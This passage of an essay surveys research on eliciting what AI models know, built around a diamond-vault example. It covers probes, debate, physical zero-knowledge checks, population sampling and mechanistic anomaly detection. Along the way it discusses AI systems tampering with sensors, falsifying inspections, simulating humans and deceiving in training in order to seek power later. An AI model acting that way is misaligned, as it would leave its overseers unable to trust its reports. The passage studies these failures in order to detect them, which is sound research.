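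Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another safeguard. Researchers often train probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, they assign every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to output it. The language model can't have encoded these random labels, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simpler one scores 96% and 71%. The simpler probe's selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its score on the real task is better evidence about the model. They found that several popular probes had low selectivity.

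The control detects a probe that memorizes but may not detect one that reasons. A human simulator, for example, might do badly on random labels and so appear highly selective, even though its conclusion about the diamond would be its own rather than the model's.

### Maps that fit any network

Interventions test what the network does with a piece of information, but they don't solve this problem if the extractor is too flexible, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

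One of their tasks is to complete the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm could store whether the giver was named first or second, and then output the other name. To test whether a network works this way, one runs it on another sentence in which the giver is named first, and copies the part of the activations that supposedly stores this fact into the original run. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi".

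To find the right part of the activations, the researcher trains a map that converts them into new variables. She then swaps some of these variables between the two runs and converts the result back. With sufficiently complex maps, the swap had the predicted effect in 100% of test cases, even in untrained networks with random weights. It also worked in small trained networks that couldn't do the task.

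Sutter and colleagues proved a general version for networks that solve the task. If the activations in every layer still determine the input, every output can result from some set of activations, and a few further conditions hold, then a suitable map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activations, do the algorithm's computation itself, and choose activations that make the network output the result.

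The theorem doesn't prove that such a map is easy to find. On another task, the researchers trained maps that failed to match one of three algorithms to the network, and they suspect the maps were too small. But the experiments on random networks show that training can find misleading maps.

Linear maps avoid the problem in most cases. In the test with Juana and Kristi, they came close to a perfect match only once the network had learned the task. But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. If she allows more complex maps, she has no principled limit on their complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A comparison with an untrained network helps, because a map that fits both networks equally well is no evidence of what the model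 learned in training. Bellare and Goldreich didn't need to restrict the form of an extractor, because on a hard problem no extractor can succeed without the prover.

### What the surrounding text does to a probe

A person's belief about whether London is in England doesn't depend on the last sentence she read, but the rating a truth probe gives a statement in a language model can. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models statements about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a conclusion, such as "The children are wet." The probes' ratings of the conclusion generally depended on the statement before it. That is reasonable when the earlier statement is relevant, but unrelated statements often changed the rating too.

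If a text makes a relevant claim, such as that the children are in the water, the model could rate the conclusion by assuming the claim is true or by using its own estimate of whether it is. A probe may therefore measure what follows from the text rather than what the model believes. If a model controls a vault and someone writes "the diamond is safe" in its prompt, such a probe may report that the diamond is safe even if the model believes otherwise.

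Schouten and colleagues also shifted the representation of the first statement along the probe's truth direction. This changed the conclusion's position along the same direction, which suggests that the model uses that direction when it draws inferences. The evidence is weaker than that from the Othello experiment, because they measured the effect along the probe's own direction rather than in the model's answers.

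### Four standards for belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised some of these doubts early on, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They repeated two experiments with truth probes, including the one by Burns and colleagues. According to Schouten and colleagues' summary, the probes failed on negated versions of the statements, even when their training had included negated statements. A probe that labels both a claim and its negation true can hardly be measuring beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a probe may detect some other property that usually accompanies truth in the training text, such as being widely believed.

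They didn't conclude that language models have no beliefs. A model that keeps track of what is true may predict text better, so training could well produce something like belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it mostly matches the truth on subjects where one would expect the model to be right.
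- *Coherence*: it respects logic, so that a claim and its negation receive opposite values.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works for chemistry.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

These conditions are meant to work together. A representation of what most people believe would probably do well on the first three, and it could also pass the fourth, since keeping track of human opinion would help a model predict human writing. The conditions also apply to a representation as a whole. If a probe meets all four, its user has reason to trust it in general, but the conditions don't test any single answer about the diamond.

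The condition of use is harder to apply to the SmartVault than to Othello. Suppose the predictor represents a theft hidden from the camera by a screen. The human simulator relies on the variables for what the camera sees. If a researcher changes these so that the pedestal looks empty, the predicted video changes. The direct translator relies on the variable for the diamond's location. If she changes that from "gone" to "on the pedestal", the predicted video stays the same, because the camera films the screen either way. A simple test of use would therefore favour the human simulator.

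She could instead ask for the video that the model predicts after someone removes the screen. Changing the variable for the diamond's location should then make the diamond appear, while changing only the picture on the screen should make no difference. Unlike checking the answer, this test doesn't require her to know whether a theft has taken place. But it works only if the real diamond would eventually affect something the model predicts. If the thief left a copy that looks the same in every video, changing the variable for the real diamond would have no visible effect.

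## Can the check be rebuilt from measurements, samples or human judgement?

A copy that looks like the diamond in every video may still differ from it in hardness or in how it scatters neutrons. If the vault's owner could consult something other than the video, she might be able to check the claim. Some proof systems keep the prover, the verifier and the random challenges, but also let the verifier use a measuring device, draw a random sample or ask a person for a judgement.

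### Comparing warheads

Arms-control inspectors face a similar difficulty. A country presents a closed container and says it holds a nuclear warhead due for dismantling. The inspectors want to be sure it isn't a dummy, but the host country won't let them see a secret design. One solution is a device that measures the object and shows only pass or fail. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* points out that both sides have to trust the same device. The host worries that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has tampered with it.

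In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a method that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. They illustrate theirs with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number:

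1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair contain the same large number of marbles, which she picks at random for each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that the numbers match within each pair.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts again and accepts if the two totals are equal.

Suppose one bag contains 40 marbles and the other 43. To make the totals equal, Alice has to prepare a pair of buckets that differ by three, and Bob has to leave that pair until last. The chance of this is 1 in 10, and three repetitions reduce it to 1 in 1,000.

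In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that arrive at each point. These counts alone would form a picture of the design, so the host preloads the detectors, out of the inspectors' sight, with the complement of that picture. If 300 of 1,200 neutrons get through the genuine warhead at some point, the host preloads 900 there. The inspectors then see about 1,200 everywhere and learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 400 neutrons through at that point, the detector shows 1,300 instead.

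A dishonest host could preload 800 to suit the dummy. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which preloaded detectors go with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead they already believe is genuine. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds for ten objects. The host's best strategy is to present nine dummies with nine matching preloads and one honest preload. The honest preload goes to the reference warhead one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the inspectors miss a mismatch 10% of the time, the host goes undetected with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

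Philippe and colleagues also built a small version, with aluminium and steel cubes under a hood in place of a warhead:

| Object under the hood | Result |
|---|---|
| Same pattern of cubes as the reference | No difference beyond random noise |
| Pattern swapped from left to right | Clearly detected |
| One steel cube added or removed | Clearly detected |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Borderline (noise alone would produce such a result 1.3% of the time) |

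They used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Simulations by Glaser and colleagues suggest that the method could also detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead. Their later paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), relies on calculations too.

### A measurement in place of a witness

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) formally defines such protocols. Cryptographers often define a secure protocol by comparing it with an ideal one in which a trusted third party carries out the task. In the ideal version of an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the prover hands a witness to the third party, who checks it and announces the result. In the physical version, the third party measures the object instead, so nobody needs a witness. The prover's advantage over the verifier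 is access to the object rather than secret knowledge.

Fisch and colleagues conclude that their physical proofs are not proofs of knowledge, because there is nothing for an extractor to extract. Alice can pass the marble test without counting her marbles or even knowing that the two numbers are equal. Such a measurement could convince the vault's owner that the diamond is there, but it wouldn't show that her AI system knew it.

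Under the definition, mathematics can show that a protocol is secure if each physical step works as it should, but it can't show that a seal stays shut or that a detector works. Fisch and colleagues' simplest example is litmus paper. Alice wants to prove that a solution is acidic without revealing how acidic, so Bob first tries her paper on solutions whose acidity he knows, then watches it change colour in hers. This resembles testing a probe on statements with known answers. Bob's inference is safer because litmus paper reacts to acid in the same way whether or not he knows the solution, whereas a reporter may behave differently when nobody can check it.

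Sometimes the verifier doesn't need a measuring device of her own. Suppose a suspect's defence team wants to prove that his DNA differs from a sample found at a crime scene. The police pick one of two covered test tubes at random, and the team has to say which sample it contains. If the two DNA profiles are identical, the team can only guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. The police therefore learn that the profiles differ without analysing either one. They only have to keep their choice secret, using seals and covers.

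The vault's AI could use the same method to prove that it can tell two stones apart, even if no jeweller can. But this would show only that the stones differ. To find out whether the stone in the vault is the diamond, the owner would need another stone she already knew was genuine, just as the inspectors need a reference warhead.

The warhead protocol also depends on control of the equipment and on the physical assumption that any significantly different object gives different neutron counts at some angle and energy. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, ask who supplies an inspection device and who has it last before use, because that party has the best opportunity to tamper with it. Bubble detectors, which record neutrons as visible bubbles in a gel, reduce the risk because they contain no electronics to hack. *A physical unclonable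 neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspectors make the detectors themselves and record how each one scatters laser light, which gives them a private list of its responses.

In the SmartVault, the AI system controls the sensors. If it can change what the neutron detector reports, the owner's data may again be the same whether or not the diamond is there.

### Checking a room without trusted sensors

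Some researchers have tried to do without trusted sensors. *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) starts with temperature. The verifier makes a chip whose answers to numerical challenges change unpredictably with its temperature. Before giving it to the prover, she records its answers to many random challenges at each of several temperatures. When the prover later claims that the chip is at, say, 20°C, she sends him some of the challenges she recorded at that temperature and compares his answers with hers. She then deletes those entries so that she never reuses them.

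Rührmair and colleagues call the chip a "witness object", although it isn't a witness in the cryptographic sense. Its correct answers show that this chip was at 20°C when it produced them, but they don't show the temperature of the rest of the building if the prover could have put the chip in a refrigerator.

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, turned a room into such an object. They placed empty steel drums in a metal container about six metres long, together with two antennas and twenty small motorised mirrors. A challenge specifies the angle of every mirror. A radio signal travels between the antennas, bouncing off the mirrors, walls and drums, and the response is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies. Moving a drum by about a millimetre changed the response by more than the usual noise.

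The inspector visits once, installs the system, records the responses to a secret list of random challenges and leaves. From then on, she sends challenges remotely, perhaps one a minute, and the host must answer each within a short time. She mixes in random challenges whose answers she doesn't know, to make her list last longer. Since the host can't tell which ones she can check, he has to answer all of them correctly.

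This is a serious reply to the argument from worlds A and B, which assumed that the owner's data are the same in both. A thief can make a camera show the same picture in both worlds by preparing it in advance, but he can't do this with the response to a challenge he hasn't seen. Once he has disturbed the room, he has to compute the response in time or produce it with a replica. So whether the data can be identical depends on what he can build and compute, and cryptographers base most of their protocols on assumptions of that kind.

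Tobisch and colleagues tested the assumption in several ways. They estimate that the mirrors have at least 10^18 distinguishable settings, far too many to record. A full simulation of the radio waves would involve about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest current simulations. Machine learning is the more realistic threat, although their best neural network couldn't predict the responses well enough after training on about a million of them. By extrapolation, they expect it to succeed with about 11 million, which would take about eight weeks of continuous measurement to collect.

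Eight weeks isn't long for a system that runs the vault all year. The owner could add more mirrors, but the results suggest that the data an attacker needs grow only polynomially with the number of mirrors. In a well-designed cryptographic scheme, the work needed for the best known attack grows much faster than that. Rührmair and colleagues limit the prover only by "current technology", which is reasonable if the prover is a rival government. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work if the AI system had technology that no human understands.

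Moving machinery in the vault is another difficulty, because each movement would change the responses and make the secret list useless. Tobisch and colleagues suggest a "room within a room" for some applications. The owner could seal the diamond in a small container with its own mirrors, and the rest of the vault could then move freely. But she would still have to know that the diamond was real when she sealed the container. The experiment also used drums, and radio waves with a wavelength of several centimetres, so it doesn't show whether the system would notice someone swapping a small diamond for a copy between two challenges.

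### Proofs about a population

The owner can also gather evidence directly by opening vaults at random, as she did to estimate a reporter's error rate. An untrusted prover can sometimes help a verifier learn much more from a limited sample.

Companies that buy machine-learning models need this kind of help. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026) describes a client who sends data to a service provider and receives a trained model. The client wants to verify the model with less data, worse data or less time than training would require. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began the study of interactive proofs for this task in 2021 and called it PAC verification, after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

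If the provider says that the model makes errors on 20% of cases, the client can test this on a few hundred labelled examples, however complicated the model is. But the provider may also claim that no model of the same type does much better. Testing one model can't confirm this, because the claim is about all the others. A 20% error rate might mean that a better model exists, or that the data is too noisy for any model to do better. The client could train the best model herself, but that may take far more examples than she has.

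Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that for some types of model, a conversation with the provider lets the client verify the claim with far fewer examples than training would require. For other types, verifying takes nearly as many. The client may also be able to use a weaker kind of data. In some proofs of this kind, the provider can ask for the correct label of any example it chooses, while the client sees only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends this work with protocols for several classes of yes-or-no functions.

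Herman and Rothblum studied proofs about a population, such as how many different values occur in it. With N possible values, estimating the number that occur from a sample alone takes on the order of N / log N draws. They showed in 2022 that a verifier who can talk to an untrusted prover needs only about √N draws. For a million possible values, N / log N is about 72,000 and √N is 1,000, although both figures leave out factors that matter in practice.

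The square root comes from counting coincidences. If the verifier draws 10,000 times from a million equally common values, there are about 50 million pairs of draws, and about 50 will match. If only half a million values occur, about 100 pairs will match, so she can easily tell the two cases apart. This count fails if some values are much more common than others. The prover therefore states how common each value in the verifier's sample is, and the verifier tests these statements against the sample.

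All these proofs assume that the sample is random and that the verifier sees the correct value for each draw. For the owner, this means the AI system must not influence which vaults she opens, and opening a vault must show whether the diamond is real. If both conditions hold, the system can commit to an answer for each of 10,000 vaults, and she can open 300 of them to test its claim about the error rate. But if only one answer is false, her sample will miss it 97% of the time.

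A probabilistically checkable proof avoids this problem because its format spreads any error over the whole text. Vaults have no such format, so a theft from one leaves the other 9,999 unchanged.

Someone who works on these proofs could fairly answer that many important claims about AI are about populations. Goldwasser and colleagues' lecture notes list average accuracy and fairness among the properties a client may want to verify. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models can reasonably decide by their error rates. But the list also includes understanding when a model is correct, which is closer to what the owner of a single vault wants to know.

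### Debating a winning move

Debate replaces the single prover with two that argue against each other. Complexity theorists studied such systems around 1990. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using them to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for different answers, a person decides which argument is better, and the winner gets the reward.

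Hex, where winning moves are hard to check, shows why this could work. Suppose one debater says a certain move wins and the other says it doesn't. They can settle the matter by playing on from that move, with the first debater taking the side that made it. The judge only has to look at the final board and see who has connected their two sides. If both debaters play perfectly, the one who was right about the move wins. By the same reasoning, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE.

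Perfect play can take exponential computation, so the honest debater may lose for lack of computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They design debates for questions that a long but feasible computation can answer. In these debates, the honest side needs only a feasible amount of work, even if the dishonest side has far more computing power.

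The basic idea is to find the first point at which the debaters disagree. Suppose the computation has a million steps, and the debaters give different final results. The judge asks both for the state of the computation after half a million steps. If they agree on it, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After about twenty such questions, she reaches a single step that she can check herself. An honest debater only has to run the computation correctly and remember it.

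Some of the steps may be questions for a person, such as "Does this photograph show a scratch on the lock?" A long investigation might contain thousands of these. The judge doesn't have to answer them all, because the debate narrows them to the one or few that determine the result. So a small amount of human judgement can support an investigation that no person could carry out alone.

People don't always answer such questions the same way. If 60% of inspectors would see a scratch, the computation has to treat the answer as random, and the debaters may disagree about the percentage. Small errors in many percentages can add up to a large error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the result doesn't depend too strongly on any of these percentages.

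### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

Another difficulty arises when the debaters argue from claims that neither can fully check. Imagine a six-hundred-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A debater falsely says that the number is prime. To support this, he divides all possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. His opponent can show with a quick test that the number is composite, but such tests don't reveal the factors. So she knows that at least one of his thousand assertions is false but can't tell which. If she has to point to one, she will probably pick a true one and lose. Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but many questions have no such test.

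In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Instead of having to find the false assertion, the opponent gives a probability that each assertion is true, and the other debater has to choose one where he thinks her estimate is wrong. In the example, she could give every range a 99.9% probability of containing no factor. Those estimates are consistent with at least one of the thousand assertions being false, and the other debater can't show that any particular estimate is wrong unless he can locate a factor himself. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. The proof again assumes stability, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities don't change the answer to the main question.

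### Would debate find the missing diamond?

These theorems define the correct answer in terms of the computation and the human judgements it uses. If people would say that a forged photograph shows an intact lock, then "intact" is the correct answer to that step. The winner of a debate proves that a very long and careful investigation, using human judgement wherever it is needed, would conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter trained this way could be a much better human simulator than one that imitates a single person watching the video, but it could still be wrong about a theft that no person could recognize.

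In world A, the honest debater says that the diamond is safe, and the dishonest one says that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. In world B, there really is a screen, which the honest debater describes and the dishonest one denies. If the dishonest debater in each world says whatever the honest one would say in the other, the judge hears the same two speeches and sees the same recording in both worlds. However she decides, she is equally likely to believe in the screen in either world.

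Supporters of debate can reply that identical worlds are unusual and that people mostly lack understanding. The observer in Christiano and colleagues' example hadn't thought of the weakness that the intruder used. A debater who knew about the intrusion could name the weakness and show the judge the trace the intruder left in the data. The judge might never have found the trace alone, but could recognize it once someone pointed it out.

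Debate can also make good use of a few measurements. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to judge a digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two programs argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. Similarly, the vault's owner might be able to make only one inspection, and the debater who says that there is a screen could tell her where to look for it. But the programs in the experiment could only choose which pixels to reveal, not change them. A system that can put a false picture in front of a camera may also be able to falsify the one inspection the debate depends on.

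## Can knowledge be defined by the mechanism inside the model instead?

Inspections, samples and debates are all attempts to settle whether the diamond is in the vault. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes another method the Alignment Research Center has worked on, which instead examines how the predictor arrives at its output. The idea is to find out why the predictor normally predicts a picture of an intact diamond, and to raise an alarm when it predicts the same picture for a different reason.

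### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

In the SmartVault, the method has four steps:

1. The owner collects trusted cases, in which the cameras show the diamond staying in place and it really does stay there.
2. She finds an explanation for the predictor's output in these cases. It has to account for a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different cameras fit together, and the diamond keeps its shape and position over time.
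3. The system proposes a new plan, and the predictor again predicts an intact diamond. She tests whether the same explanation accounts for this prediction.
4. If it doesn't, she rejects the plan.

The explanation in step 2 has to show how the network's weights and usual inputs produce the pattern. It isn't enough to say that the predictor learned to match reality.

Suppose the predictor simulates the vault's physics in detail. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because the atoms reflecting the light stay in the same arrangement. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted picture doesn't change, but it now depends on the robber having made an object that reflects light in the same way. If he hacks the cameras instead, the picture no longer depends on the light in the room.

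Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would count as a different reason. The atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but in a swap, a huge disturbance happens to end in the same arrangement. No jeweller or neutron detector could find anything wrong with such a copy, but the alarm could still go off if the predictor's computation includes the swap. If the predictor has no information about the robbery, its prediction arises in the usual way and the alarm stays silent.

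An alarm means only that the prediction came about in an unusual way. It doesn't mean that the diamond is gone or show what the predictor represents instead. The owner learns less than she would from the direct translator, but she doesn't need to know which variables stand for the diamond. A program can compare the new case with the explanation even if no person understands either.

Christiano suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason after a robber acts, one could plausibly define the robber's actions as not stealing it. On this approach, a model would know that the diamond is safe if its prediction comes from the same mechanism as in the trusted cases. A detector for that mechanism outputs only a verdict on the model's computation, whereas a cryptographic extractor outputs the secret itself.

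### How clean must the trusted cases be?

A real network may predict an intact diamond for many reasons, and a few of the trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano proposes a cautious rule. Suppose four reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but she is confident that the bad ones account for at most 1% of the cases in total. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones.

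The first three reasons cover 99.5%, so the fourth might be tampering, and a new case that depends on it sets off the alarm. A new case that depends on the third doesn't, because the other reasons cover only 90.5%.

This rule causes false alarms if there are many reasons that each account for few cases. With a thousand equally common reasons, each accounts for 0.1% of the cases, which is below the owner's limit of 1%, so any of them might be the bad one and every new case sets off the alarm. She could lower the limit if she trusts her data enough, or have the system choose plans that succeed for roughly the usual mix of reasons.

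Setting the limit too low is more dangerous. If one kind of tampering accounts for 2% of the trusted cases and the owner allows for only 1%, every acceptable set must include it, and the detector will treat it as normal. To choose the limit, she has to know how often the diamond was really there, so the method still needs ground truth, though only for the trusted cases. She can get it by opening those vaults or, as when training a reporter, by letting a weak AI system operate them.

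But a weak system can't carry out the complicated defences she wanted a powerful one for. As she restricts the trusted cases more closely, they contain fewer good reasons.

### A new reason need not be a bad one

Suppose nobody tried to rob any of the trusted vaults, but now a robber arrives and the system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so the alarm may go off just as it would for tampering. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver objected that the important cases will typically be like this one, because people will want powerful systems to do things for unusual reasons.

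Christiano replies that a system can do better than any person without a new kind of mechanism. It might stop robbers in ways that nobody understands, as long as the diamond still appears on camera because it is there. In some other uses of the method, people could examine each flagged case more closely. His main reply is that several sensors together can identify the diamond better than one.

Suppose the diamond lies on a pressure plate. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason when a clever defence keeps the diamond safe in a new way. If a thief tampers with both sensors, however, they agree because of the tampering. The detector would therefore trace the causes of the two readings to the earliest point they share, and raise an alarm if this isn't the usual one. Christiano thinks this could work for simple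 kinds of explanation, but whether it works in general depends on how one defines explanations.

The owner might also ask what the sensors would show if the system carried out only part of its plan, but this test can flag an honest plan. Half-finished tampering often leaves one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, much like the failed attempts that Roger and colleagues' best detector learned from. But if a thief attacks all the cameras and the system defends them, carrying out only half of that defence would also leave the cameras disagreeing.

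It can also be unclear whether a model produces two outputs for the same reason. A model might make accurate predictions in training only because they help it survive, and later make false ones because they help it gain power. Christiano hopes to detect this change, since the model's outputs vary with its beliefs during training and with its strategy later. But the model can also be described as always outputting whatever serves its goal, and under that description its reason hasn't changed. A definition of knowledge by mechanism needs a rule for choosing between such descriptions.

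### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that the predictor's behaviour has an explanation. Mathematicians make a similar assumption about numbers, and would look for a reason if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Neyman proposed an exact version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

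His version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that one can always recover the input from the output. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would. The probability that none does is about e^(−1,024), or less than 1 in 10^444. Yet some circuits have this property, such as the circuit that flips every bit. The reason is obvious from its structure, since it turns the ten final zeros into ten ones.

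According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit C and a string w, and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has the property P, V accepts some w whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no w at all.

The string w serves as an explanation. The relation between a circuit and its explanation has the form of an NP relation, because the circuit is the input, the explanation is a short witness, and V is a fast check.

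But a witness in this relation proves less than a factor of a number does. V may accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property, provided this happens for at most 1% of random circuits. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. Such a circuit has a roughly 37% chance of having the property. V has to accept all those that do, and since nothing obvious distinguishes them from the others, it will probably accept some that don't.

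If V could make no mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Any logical formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit that reads its first n bits as values for those variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the circuit leaves the last n bits alone, and otherwise it flips them. This circuit has the property P exactly when the formula has no solution, so a perfect V would accept short proofs that formulas have no solution. Nobody knows how to write such proofs in general.

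The verifier also has the entire circuit, which determines whether the property holds, just as a Hex position determines whether a move wins. A network's weights and input are likewise enough to determine why it produces a certain picture, but they may not be enough to determine where the diamond is. We could use even a perfect explanation of the predictor to learn about the diamond only because someone knew where it was in the trusted cases.

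### Evidence for and against

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The main argument for it is that mathematicians have usually found reasons for surprising patterns, even where they lack a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. There is a good informal argument for this, but the known proofs depend on strong unproved assumptions. V would have to accept informal arguments like this one.

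Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A refutation would also be very hard to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that refuting the conjecture would prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, and V could check ordinary proofs, which would make the conjecture true.

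The same post gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. Under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which V rejects any desired share below 100% of the random circuits that lack the property, not just 99%. The stronger version is harder to believe, and the post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. However, V's running time may grow very quickly as the share approaches 100%, so the argument doesn't show that the conjecture implies NP = coNP.

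Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, begin to extend the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. A pattern in a network's outputs is surprising only if the outputs would otherwise be nearly independent. Using an approximation for very wide networks with random weights, they show that this near-independence requires a nonlinear activation function (the simple function that each unit applies to its input) whose average over normally distributed inputs is zero.

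The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this condition. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one such layer, and they become more alike with each further layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function's output solves the problem.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of the conjecture for networks that meet the condition. It concerns the property that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They don't claim that the conjecture is true. If it is, rare behaviour probably comes with structure that researchers can detect. If it isn't, inscrutable networks may be common and may include some of the AI models that people use.

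### Finding an explanation

The conjecture implies that a short explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it, just as a large number can have factors that nobody is able to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding explanations as the likely main technical risk of the Center's plan.

Cryptography gives a reason for pessimism. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble programs so that no efficient analysis of the scrambled code can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. In its review of the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center cited such scrambling as an objection to proposals to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to models of human behaviour. A scrambled human simulator would give the same answers without any recognizable resemblance.

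In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center replies that one should record each new piece of the network's structure as it forms during training. Ordinary training builds a network step by step, so this record might contain structure that is too hard to recover from the finished weights. But the researcher writes that the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning such structure into a useful explanation.

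Recent progress has been on a related but easier task. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports that the Center focused in 2025 on predicting neural networks' outputs more efficiently than by running them on random inputs (sampling). It now has an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights. On average over random weights, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. These results are for networks with random weights, whereas the vault's predictor would be trained.

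Christiano became the Center's executive director again in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is feasible for neural networks. He hopes that if training can find a complicated behaviour, a similar search can find its explanation using comparable resources. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

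Even with an explanation, it may be hard to tell which reason applies in a new case. A simple test for primes picks several random numbers a and accepts n if, for each of them, a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. The prime 563 passes because all primes do. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each 1 less than a prime factor of 561. A better test quickly tells these two cases apart, but nobody has shown that such a test exists for every pair of mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is about this problem.

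Existing anomaly detectors, such as those tested on quirky models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, mostly avoid these difficulties by flagging unusual activations without explaining them.

### Working without a definition

One could also put off defining knowledge. Christiano and colleagues hold that research on ELK can proceed by studying unambiguous failures, in which a model clearly knows better than it reports. They point out that everyone understands what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in a room. If a training method produces a false report in such a case, researchers can reject the method without first defining knowledge.

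They apply this standard strictly and reject a method if it fails in any imagined case that is possible, however unlikely. Their example of a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is much tidier than a real network, but they would find it odd if a method worked on real networks and failed on this simple example.

The history of cryptography gives this position some support, since researchers built useful protocols before Bellare and Goldreich published their exact definition.

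But the earlier definitions failed for some provers in between the clear cases, although they worked in the clear cases themselves. Researchers who study only clear failures of AI models could miss a similar problem.

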